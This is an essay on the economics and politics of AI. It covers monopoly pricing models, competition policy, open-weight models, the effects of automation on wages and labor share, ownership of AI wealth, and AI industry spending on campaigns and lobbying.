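Expensive AI also pushes some skilled workers into local services, which can raise unskilled workers' wages there. Unskilled workers may gain overall if the work requires both groups, but both groups still lose if they can easily replace each other.

The national loss depends most on the assumption that the supplier's profits leave the country. If those profits went to local shareholders who spent them at home, much of the loss would disappear. Athey and Scott Morton think the assumption also roughly fits a country with its own AI companies, if their profits don't circulate widely. The lack of exports also matters. In a simpler version of the model, where every product sells at a fixed world price, cheaper AI always raises national income, although some workers still lose. The size of the loss also depends on how productive displaced workers are in their next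 jobs. Because the model assumes AI has already been invented, it can't show whether lower fees would slow research.

If AI does the work of call centers everywhere, a country that exports call-center services loses income even if it can buy AI cheaply. The OECD expects countries without strong AI industries to become more productive but keep little of the rent, and to face more risk from export controls and service interruptions. Many languages are still unsupported by most models, and performance in others is often much worse than in English. Some suppliers may not adapt their products to a small country, which would leave it with fewer competing suppliers than the world market has.

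### When a country makes its own AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different conclusion about displaced workers. In their model, some workers help build AI (such as machine learning engineers), some compete with it (such as customer service agents), and some do neither (such as nurses and teachers). While AI is spreading, employers use both AI and people for the same tasks, so the wage of workers who compete with AI must equal AI's price.

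In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, which slows its deployment. Total output is lower than under competition and engineers' wages rise by less, but the wages of workers who compete with AI also fall by less. Before any taxes, monopoly therefore protects these workers, whereas it harms them in Athey and Scott Morton's model. The results differ because employers in Jackson and Kanik's model can shift gradually between AI and people, so a slightly higher AI price immediately helps workers. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a firm either uses AI for everything it can or doesn't use it at all. Which assumption is more realistic probably varies by job. A call center can change its mix of people and software from month to month, but a company that has closed its translation department is unlikely to reopen it after a modest price increase.

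Jackson and Kanik find that every group of workers can do better than under monopoly if the government restores competition and then taxes the engineers' gains to compensate those who lose, so they don't recommend monopoly as a way of protecting workers. The government can restore competition by capping the price of AI or by taxing away all of the monopolist's profit. The profit tax works only because they assume that a company that keeps no profit would still produce the competitive amount, but a real company might stop investing.

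If the government taxes only part of the profit, the monopolist keeps restricting output. A profit tax also brings in too little at first to compensate the affected workers. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, monopoly profits don't cover those workers' losses until AI is about six times as productive as when firms first found it worth using. Until then, the government also needs to tax the people who build AI. The model leaves out unemployment, and Jackson and Kanik don't try to settle whether monopoly profits speed up the development of AI.

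Unemployment complicates the case for competition. Shim and Koh (2026), in *Taxing AI?*, model displaced workers who need time to find new jobs. In their model, fully correcting for monopoly greatly increases output but also adds to unemployment, so the government has to weigh the two effects. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

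### Mergers and partnerships

Merger review protects the number of competitors, which can have a large effect on price. Lehr and Restrepo extend their formula to several identical companies that compete by choosing how much AI to supply. If the companies only maximize profit, the markup in the Lerner rule is divided by the number of companies. With a market elasticity of 2, one company charges twice its cost, two charge 1.33 times and four charge 1.14 times. A merger that reduces four companies to three raises the price by 5%, while a merger of the last two raises it by 50%.

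Authorities have stopped at least one large deal in chips. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal about two months later. Partnerships between cloud companies and model developers have been harder to deal with, because an investor can gain influence without buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft hadn't gained control. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2024. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with cloud companies and warned that such deals could lock developers in.

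Companies can also avoid a formal takeover by hiring a start-up's staff. After Microsoft hired staff from Inflection in 2024, the CMA treated the deal as a merger but cleared it. The European Commission dropped its own review when the EU's highest court limited its power to examine small deals.

Strict rules on partnerships could reduce competition if they cut off new developers' funding, much of which has come from cloud companies. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face raises a different problem, because the two companies mostly work at different stages of the supply chain. The main risk is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face's website to favor models that run best on Nvidia's chips.

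Ordinary merger review also matters among businesses that use AI, because competition makes them pass their savings on to customers. The early evidence is fairly reassuring. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of firm-level data, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. For generative AI, it found signs of opportunities for smaller firms, alongside advantages for firms that were already strong. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, use a model to predict that industries will probably become less concentrated as more firms adopt AI.

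### Self-preferencing and switching

Self-preferencing means favoring your own products on a platform you control. A company that owns a phone's operating system, for example, could make its own AI assistant the default and give rival assistants worse access to the phone. The models above don't include a separate platform, so they can't be used to estimate the harm, but the Lerner rule gives a rough idea. If better access to rivals raised the elasticity of demand for the company's assistant from 2 to 5, its most profitable price would fall from twice marginal cost to 1.25 times marginal cost.

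The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts self-preferencing by the largest platforms and requires them to let users move their data elsewhere. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows it to impose rules on Google's conduct. In the United States, a federal court ruled in September 2025 that Google couldn't sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. It ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell Chrome.

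Antitrust enforcement can be too slow for a market where the leading models change every few months. The US government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and the court did not decide on remedies until almost five years later. Rules that apply in advance, like the EU's, avoid some of the delay, but regulators then have to guess which practices will matter.

Interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, and data portability make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, which they often don't do even when they can. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of firms using several models grew over time, but most still concentrated their use on one. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended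 that the authority consider strategic market status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

Security is the most common objection to interoperability rules. Apple withheld some of its AI features in the EU in 2024 because, it said, the rules could put users' data at risk. Apple has an interest in weaker rules, but giving another company's assistant access to someone's messages does create a risk. The OECD notes that security concerns could also strengthen the large integrated companies if customers buy AI and security together.

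### Regulating prices and access

A price cap is the most direct remedy in the models. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a government can use one to restore the competitive outcome, and in Athey and Scott Morton's model a cap works if it covers both fees. Existing law gives authorities limited help in controlling high prices. In the United States, a company that gained its monopoly lawfully may charge a high price, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004. EU and British law forbid dominant companies from charging unfair prices, but an authority must first show what a fair price would be.

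That would be difficult for AI. A cap on the price per token could fail if the supplier's model used more tokens for each job. The cap also has to cover the cost of training. In the earlier example of a model that cost $1 billion to train and 1 cent per request to run, a cap of 1 cent would leave the developer $1 billion short however many requests it served. A cap of 1.1 cents would let it break even after a trillion requests, but with nothing left for failed experiments or a better model. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that tight limits on profit could weaken the incentive to innovate. This objection is strongest for models, where profits pay for rapid improvement and competition already limits prices.

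Regulators could instead require a dominant supplier to serve every customer on equal terms. This would help rivals that depend on its chips, cloud or models, while leaving overall prices to the market. But a strict rule could have forced Anthropic to release its Mythos models more widely, despite the cybersecurity risk. An access rule would therefore need a safety exception, which suppliers would be tempted to overuse.

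### Open-weight models

An open-weight model limits what a dominant supplier can charge, because any company with enough chips can offer the model. In the earlier example, AI can do the task for 5. If an open-weight model also costs 5 to run but makes mistakes that cost the employer another 15, the dominant supplier can charge at most 20, instead of 90.

In practice the price ceiling seems to be loose. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of comparable intelligence. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones, in OpenRouter data covering just under 1% of the market. Customers may be paying for quality that benchmarks miss, or they may find switching too much trouble. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers elsewhere may respond even less to price.

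Governments have mostly tolerated or encouraged open weights. A 2024 US government report advised against restricting them at that time, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their development. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

The safety objection to open weights is that a developer can't take a model back after publishing them. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it or cut them off. The danger grows as models become better at hacking or at giving advice on biological weapons. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments weigh such national security concerns against the effect of open models on prices. They add that DeepSeek's success showed how hard it is to stop other countries from catching up. A government that bans open weights may lose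 the competition that holds down prices at home while the models remain available elsewhere. Governments could instead allow open weights up to a certain level of capability, but the strongest closed models, for which a supplier can charge most, would then face less competition from open ones.

### Public computing capacity

Governments can also buy computers and offer them to researchers and start-ups. This lowers the cost of entry and gives a country that imports AI an alternative if its supplier raises prices. The United States began piloting a national AI research resource in January 2024. The EU is setting up "AI factories" around public supercomputers. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025.

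These projects are small compared with private spending. The five largest US technology firms are forecast to invest more than 2,000 times the cost of Isambard-AI in 2026. Public spending on the scale of Isambard-AI won't create a new frontier developer. Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips, so part of the money went to the supplier with the most market power.

A smaller, more realistic goal is to strengthen a country's bargaining position. Athey and Scott Morton point out that this position depends on the country's alternatives, including its own data, computing power and skilled people. A government that can run a good open-weight model for its hospitals and tax offices doesn't have to accept whatever a foreign supplier charges, even if the model is a few months behind the best.

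## How automation moves income from workers to owners

Automation can lower the share of income that goes to workers even if many suppliers compete and AI is cheap. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how using the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks. In the model, employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

### Tasks, output and pay

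When machines take over tasks that people used to do, the labor share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. But automation also makes output cheaper, so customers can afford more of everything, including what people still make. This productivity effect raises the demand for workers. New tasks for people may also appear, an effect called reinstatement. Computers, for example, took over much of the work of filing clerks and created work for programmers.

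Imagine an economy with ten tasks, in which customers spend a tenth of their money on each. People do six of them, so they earn 60 out of an output of 100. The table shows some of the things that could happen next. (The output figures are invented.)

| | Tasks done by people | Output | Labor share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 of 10 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Machines take two tasks and are slightly cheaper than people | 4 of 10 | 105 | 40% | 42 |
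| Machines take two tasks and are far cheaper | 4 of 10 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| The same, but two new human tasks appear | 6 of 12 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Machines take four tasks and no new ones appear | 2 of 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Total pay can rise while the labor share falls. In the third row, the share drops from 60% to 40%, but output doubles, so total pay rises from 60 to 80. In the last row, the share drops to 20% and total pay falls to 40. When output doubles, total pay rises as long as workers keep more than 30% of output. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the effects of extra growth and a lower labor share on total pay almost exactly cancel out.

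The second row is the bad case that people tend to overlook, where machines are good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and self-checkout machines are a common example. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) concludes that workers should hope AI is vastly better than people at whatever it takes over. A monopolist with excellent AI could still leave workers close to the situation in the second row by charging just under the cost of a person.

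These totals can hide large differences between workers, which AI sometimes narrows. Marciniak describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40% less time, and the weaker writers improved most. So AI could make pay more equal among people who keep their jobs while moving income from workers as a group to owners.

### From modest gains to collapsing wages

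Acemoglu also made the best-known modest forecast, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is short enough to write down:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of US work tasks were exposed to AI and that employers would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, he calculated that productivity would rise by less than 0.7% over the decade. He still expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

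His estimate of exposure goes back to early 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. AI agents can now carry out long jobs by themselves, so 4.6% is probably far too low. If AI did 30% of tasks at half the cost, the same formula would give a gain of 15%. (It is an approximation that works best for small changes.)

The national statistics don't show a surge of that kind yet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is about the average since 1947 and above the 1.5% a year of 2007–2019. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so it isn't a clean test of Acemoglu's forecast. Most US establishments also don't use AI yet. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the share that do at 25%.

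Some scenarios in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) are at the other extreme. The paper ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do increasingly complex tasks as technology improves. Investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, while automation lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, output soars and wages collapse. Wages can also start falling well before that point if automation outpaces investment.

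Wages would collapse because machines would compete with people at every task. If a machine can do anything a person can do for 50 cents an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that. AI Frontiers points out that 50 cents might still buy a lot, because machines would make everything else cheaply too. That is true of software and probably of clothes, but nobody can make more land, so workers could be unable to pay their rent even if entertainment were almost free. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources such as land can also make the fall in wages worse.

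Both forecasts are based on models of tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how many tasks machines will take over, and how soon. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats the two camps as describing different stages of one transition, first an ordinary wave of automation and later an economy that needs little human work. This is plausible, but it makes today's evidence less reassuring. Rising wages now don't rule out a collapse later, because in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages rise for years before collapsing.

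### What stays scarce

There is a serious argument that workers could gain even if AI takes most of today's jobs. When a machine does something extremely well, its output gets so cheap that customers spend little on it, and most of their money goes to whatever is still slow and expensive. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. AI Frontiers gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, all of which still need people. Similarly, although computers are everywhere, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of US output.

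Say a hospital spends 50 per patient on machines that read scans and 50 on nursing. If the machines' cost falls to 5, nurses receive 50 of every 55 the hospital spends, or 91% instead of half. In the ten-task economy above, cheaper machines never raised the workers' share, because customers bought so much more of the cheap output that they kept spending a tenth of their money on it. Here, spending on scans falls because patients don't want ten times as many, and scans can't replace nursing.

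History mostly supports this argument. Farming employed 80–90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, while real income per worker is about 25 times higher. But that change took two centuries, and some people who lived through it did very badly. In 1830, English farm laborers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work. AI Frontiers notes that areas where other jobs were available had few or no riots.

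The argument also depends on human work being the scarce input. If the bottleneck is land, electricity or advanced chips, the money goes to whoever owns those. Nvidia's profits suggest that chips are one such bottleneck today.

Human services might stay scarce even if machines could provide them, because some people will always want a human teacher, nurse or musician. If machines did everything else, the labor share would equal the share of all spending that goes to these services. If that share were 20%, output would have to triple for total pay to return to 60 in the example above. This could happen if AI causes explosive growth. But it depends on people with money choosing to spend it on human services, and the rich usually save a much larger share of their income than the poor.

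### Who owns the machines

A fall in the labor share would matter much less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. The table takes three of the earlier cases and adds the income workers would get from owning 10% or 30% of the capital.

| Output and labor share | Pay | Income from capital | Workers' total income if they own 10% of capital | If they own 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with a share of 60% | 60 | 40 | 64 | 72 |
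| 200, with a share of 40% | 80 | 120 | 92 | 116 |
| 200, with a share of 20% | 40 | 160 | 56 | 88 |

In the last row, workers' pay falls by a third. They still gain overall if they own 30% of the capital, but lose if they own 10%. They break even at one sixth, or about 17%.

Ownership is far from equal among American households. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, which leaves 12% for everyone else. *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) puts the richest 1% at more than half of all stock wealth. Counting all wealth, including homes, the top 1% hold 32.5% and the bottom half 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve data reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The 12% isn't directly comparable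 with the 17% in the example, since retirement accounts, houses and small businesses are capital too. But even a comparable average would do little for a displaced worker who owns no shares.

Ownership of the AI companies themselves is narrower still, though many people own small stakes indirectly. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth around $1.1 trillion the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, values the seven founders' holdings at roughly $142 billion and those of Amazon and Google at about $316 billion, which works out to about 13% and 29% of the company. The founders hold 50.1% of shareholder votes. Anyone with an index fund owns a small part of Amazon and Google, and so of Anthropic. At OpenAI, Microsoft held about 27% and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26% after a restructuring in October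 2025. Later funding rounds have probably reduced both stakes.

The bigger problem is that ordinary savers, with a pension and a brokerage account, mostly couldn't invest in Anthropic before it went public. In March 2025 investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, about an eighteenth of its value when it went public. Some of that growth came from new money the company raised, so early investors didn't all make 18 times their stake. Still, the investment firm Iconiq has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion.

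Trammell and Patel present a theory of rising inequality in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. His critics replied that capital needs workers, so as machines and buildings accumulate, each one earns less and the workers who use them earn more. Trammell and Patel think the critics were right about the past but that their reply fails once machines can replace people. A shortage of workers would then no longer reduce the returns on extra capital, almost all income would go to owners, and those who start with more and save more would grow steadily richer than everyone else.

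Wealth gaps can widen quickly when richer families save more of their returns. In a hypothetical example, two families live off capital that returns 10% a year, and one has ten times as much as the other. The richer family saves 80% of its return and the poorer one 20%, so their fortunes grow at 8% and 2% a year. After 30 years the richer family has about 56 times as much as the other. In a fully automated economy, the poorer family could no longer use work to catch up.

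The theory holds only if machines replace people almost completely, and if the scarcity argument is right, they won't. It also depends on rich families continuing to save for generations instead of spending their money or giving it away. Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy, but the pledges aren't legally binding, and seven people's donations are a weak basis for a forecast about inequality.

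Inequality could grow in this way long before full automation. Marciniak describes models by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises the return on wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate. People with savings then gain both from owning more of what the economy produces and from earning a higher return on each dollar.

### Jobs so far

The most careful evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with occupations where it can't. The comparison controls for changes affecting each employer as a whole. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell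 by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses appeared mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, and pay hardly changed.

The gap may have grown since. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, estimated that employment in the same age group and in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below the expected level (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). However, the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

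Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, found much less in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They measured exposure by what people use the company's Claude models for at work, instead of what AI could do in principle, and used a large government household survey. Unemployment among the most exposed workers hadn't risen noticeably since late 2022. Young people seemed to be finding it harder to get hired into exposed occupations, but the effect was barely statistically significant.

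These findings conflict less than they seem to, because unemployment figures are a poor way to detect jobs that employers never offered. A graduate who would have become a programmer but works in a café instead is counted neither as unemployed nor as an exposed worker.

Freelancers have no employer to keep them on, so a fall in demand reaches them faster. Marciniak reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. A strong record didn't protect them, and some of the best seem to have lost disproportionately.

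The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, reports in *Rough time for office workers* (2026) that employment in the main white-collar industries, such as finance, information and business services, has also fallen since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. These industries account for over 40% of US output and are still expanding, so they are producing more with fewer workers. The institute names automation, including through AI, as one of several causes.

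Some of the break with the 2010s may have little to do with AI. In slides for a *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, Levanon (2026), a Burning Glass economist, noted that the US working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration policy was having a major effect on the labor market. Both would pull job growth below its old trend. But they don't explain why office jobs in particular would shrink, especially as the workforce is getting more educated.

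Companies openly blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that this count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. Its economists also found that construction employment linked to data centers had grown by 319,000 more than construction in general since 2022. Subtracting the construction figure from the layoff count would be a mistake, because the construction figure is an estimate against a trend, the layoff figure is a count of announcements, and the construction jobs end when the data centers are finished.

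The layoff counts are also erratic. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people can't have fallen that much in five months. A few big employers may account for much of the swing, or employers may have become less inclined to cite AI as the reason for cuts. Andy Challenger of the same firm has suggested that companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work.

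Goldman's wider assessment has become gloomier. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the bank's researchers saw effects only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October they thought the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are affected most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the bank's forecast that AI could displace 15 million US jobs, over 9% of the total. The layoffs counted so far come to about 1.4% of that number.

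### Interest rates, overhiring and other suspects

Much of this weakness began before AI could plausibly have caused it. The office industries were already losing jobs in late 2022, and few companies could have reorganized their offices around ChatGPT by the end of that year, since it came out on November 30. Many companies, especially in technology, had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the Burning Glass Institute names the correction of that mistake as one cause of the losses. The Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates, from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023, which hurt companies that relied on cheap financing to grow.

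Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's design deals with part of this by comparing occupations within the same company, which removes the effect of high interest rates if they force the company to cut back everywhere. This comparison doesn't help if the company cuts mostly junior software developers because it had overhired them. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations, which makes overhiring a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule out every version of it.

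Time should help separate the explanations. A company that overhired in 2021 has had five years to correct it. If the gap for young workers is still widening in late 2026, as the Stanford figure suggests, overhiring becomes a less likely cause and AI a more likely one.

All of this evidence also comes from a growing economy. The AI Frontiers roadmap cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A company may put off replacing people while sales are good and then do it all at once when sales fall. If so, the small effects measured so far are a poor guide to the next recession. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but one month's figure is only weak evidence of a downturn.

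### The falling labor share

Workers' share of US income has fallen, though the cause is less clear. The labor share in US businesses outside farming was about 64% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income fell to 49.6% in the same quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Both official measures have fallen, but their levels differ because they define the share differently. Anthropic's scenarios start from another level, about 60%.

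Workers' hourly pay and benefits still rose by 1.0% over the year after adjusting for consumer prices, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. As in the third row of the ten-task table, but on a smaller scale, workers got a smaller share of a larger total.

AI can't be responsible for most of the long decline in labor's share of income. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. GDN Online lists the usual explanations, including weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs to lower-wage countries. AI may have contributed to the latest part of the fall, but the aggregate figure can't show how much.

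The national labor share alone can't show how AI contributed to its decline. One percentage point of nonfarm business output is worth roughly $250 billion a year, and Nvidia alone earns slightly more than that at its October-quarter rate. Some of Nvidia's earnings come from customers abroad, and chip profits partly replace profits that other companies would have made. But a boom in a few extremely profitable companies could still lower the national labor share noticeably, even if AI replaced no workers. If AI were displacing workers, the labor share would fall fastest in the industries that use AI most, such as publishing and computing, where more than 60% of firms already use it.

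## How concentrated wealth becomes political power

A shareholder whose AI stocks have soared can spend the gains on politics. In *The Price of Inequality* (2012), the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that economic and political inequality reinforce each other. The rich use their influence to obtain favorable rules, such as low taxes on capital or weak enforcement of competition law. Those rules increase their economic rents, which they can spend on more influence.

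Lobbying can pay because a favorable rule brings large gains to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little. Suppose an industry faces a new tax of $2 billion a year, and lobbying that costs $50 million raises its chance of escaping the tax by 5 percentage points. The lobbying is worth $100 million to the industry in the first year alone. Divided among 250 million adults, the lost revenue comes to $8 each, which is too little for most people to organize over. (These numbers are invented.)

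Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei shares this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei imagines chip, model and application companies together worth about $30 trillion, with some personal fortunes well into the trillions. Fortunes that large would require very concentrated ownership, because even 2% of the full $30 trillion would be $600 billion, and Anthropic's seven founders each own, on average, less than 2% of their company.

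Amodei fears that a small group could control government policy while ordinary citizens lose their influence because the economy no longer needs their work. Fortune quoted him in February 2026 as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost by accident". The admission is more interesting because he is one of the people gaining that power, though his company also benefits from a reputation for candor.

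Wealth can turn into political power through campaign money and lobbying, governments' dependence on a few companies, workers' loss of economic leverage, and decisions that companies make on their own. The spending on campaigns and lobbying is well documented, but the loss of workers' leverage is mostly a prediction.

### Campaign money and lobbying

American super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center, which campaigns against big money in politics, traces spending on this scale to the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010.

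Most of the money went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First's super PACs, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). It has become harder to maintain the distinction Amodei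 drew in his January essay, where he described the company as "a policy actor and not a political one".

How much the networks had to spend is unclear. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The newsletter Citation Needed's tracker shows $80.8 million for Leading the Future's super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliate that doesn't have to name its donors.

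AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Nvidia earns that much profit in less than three hours. More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, although his supporters in the industry spent about $15 million and his opponents spent $8.1 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

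Voters often couldn't tell that the AI industry had an interest in the race. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these use whatever appeals to local voters, so a candidate's win is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

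The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised an enormous fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. The fund can influence lawmakers even if little of it is spent, because a member of Congress who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill that the industry dislikes. The PAC then has no need to run ads against her, and its influence doesn't appear in campaign records. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes much of these groups' leverage to lawmakers' fear of them.

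Lobbying continues between elections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another jump in the third quarter, as criticism of the industry grew in both parties. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that Meta spent the most of the large technology companies that quarter, at $5.9 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit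 Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter from 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations.

Lobbyists also offer knowledge that officials lack. A regulator that wanted to cap the price of AI would need to know what the next model will cost to train, and the best source is the company training it. The company may answer honestly and still steer the conversation toward rules it can accept. In a conservative newspaper column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big AI companies don't need to capture their regulations because they created them. Strict rules can suit a large company. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a developer with $25 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. The law may still be a good one, since some risks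 are worth $10 million a year to prevent, but a large company that supports it may do so partly because it burdens smaller competitors.

Campaign Legal Center recommends more disclosure, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending. Disclosure is the easiest to defend, because voters would learn who paid for an ad and anyone could still run one. Spending limits would reduce the industry's influence more, but incumbents would write them, and incumbents benefit when challengers can't afford to become known. Limits would also restrict Public First as much as Leading the Future.

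### Governments that depend on a few companies

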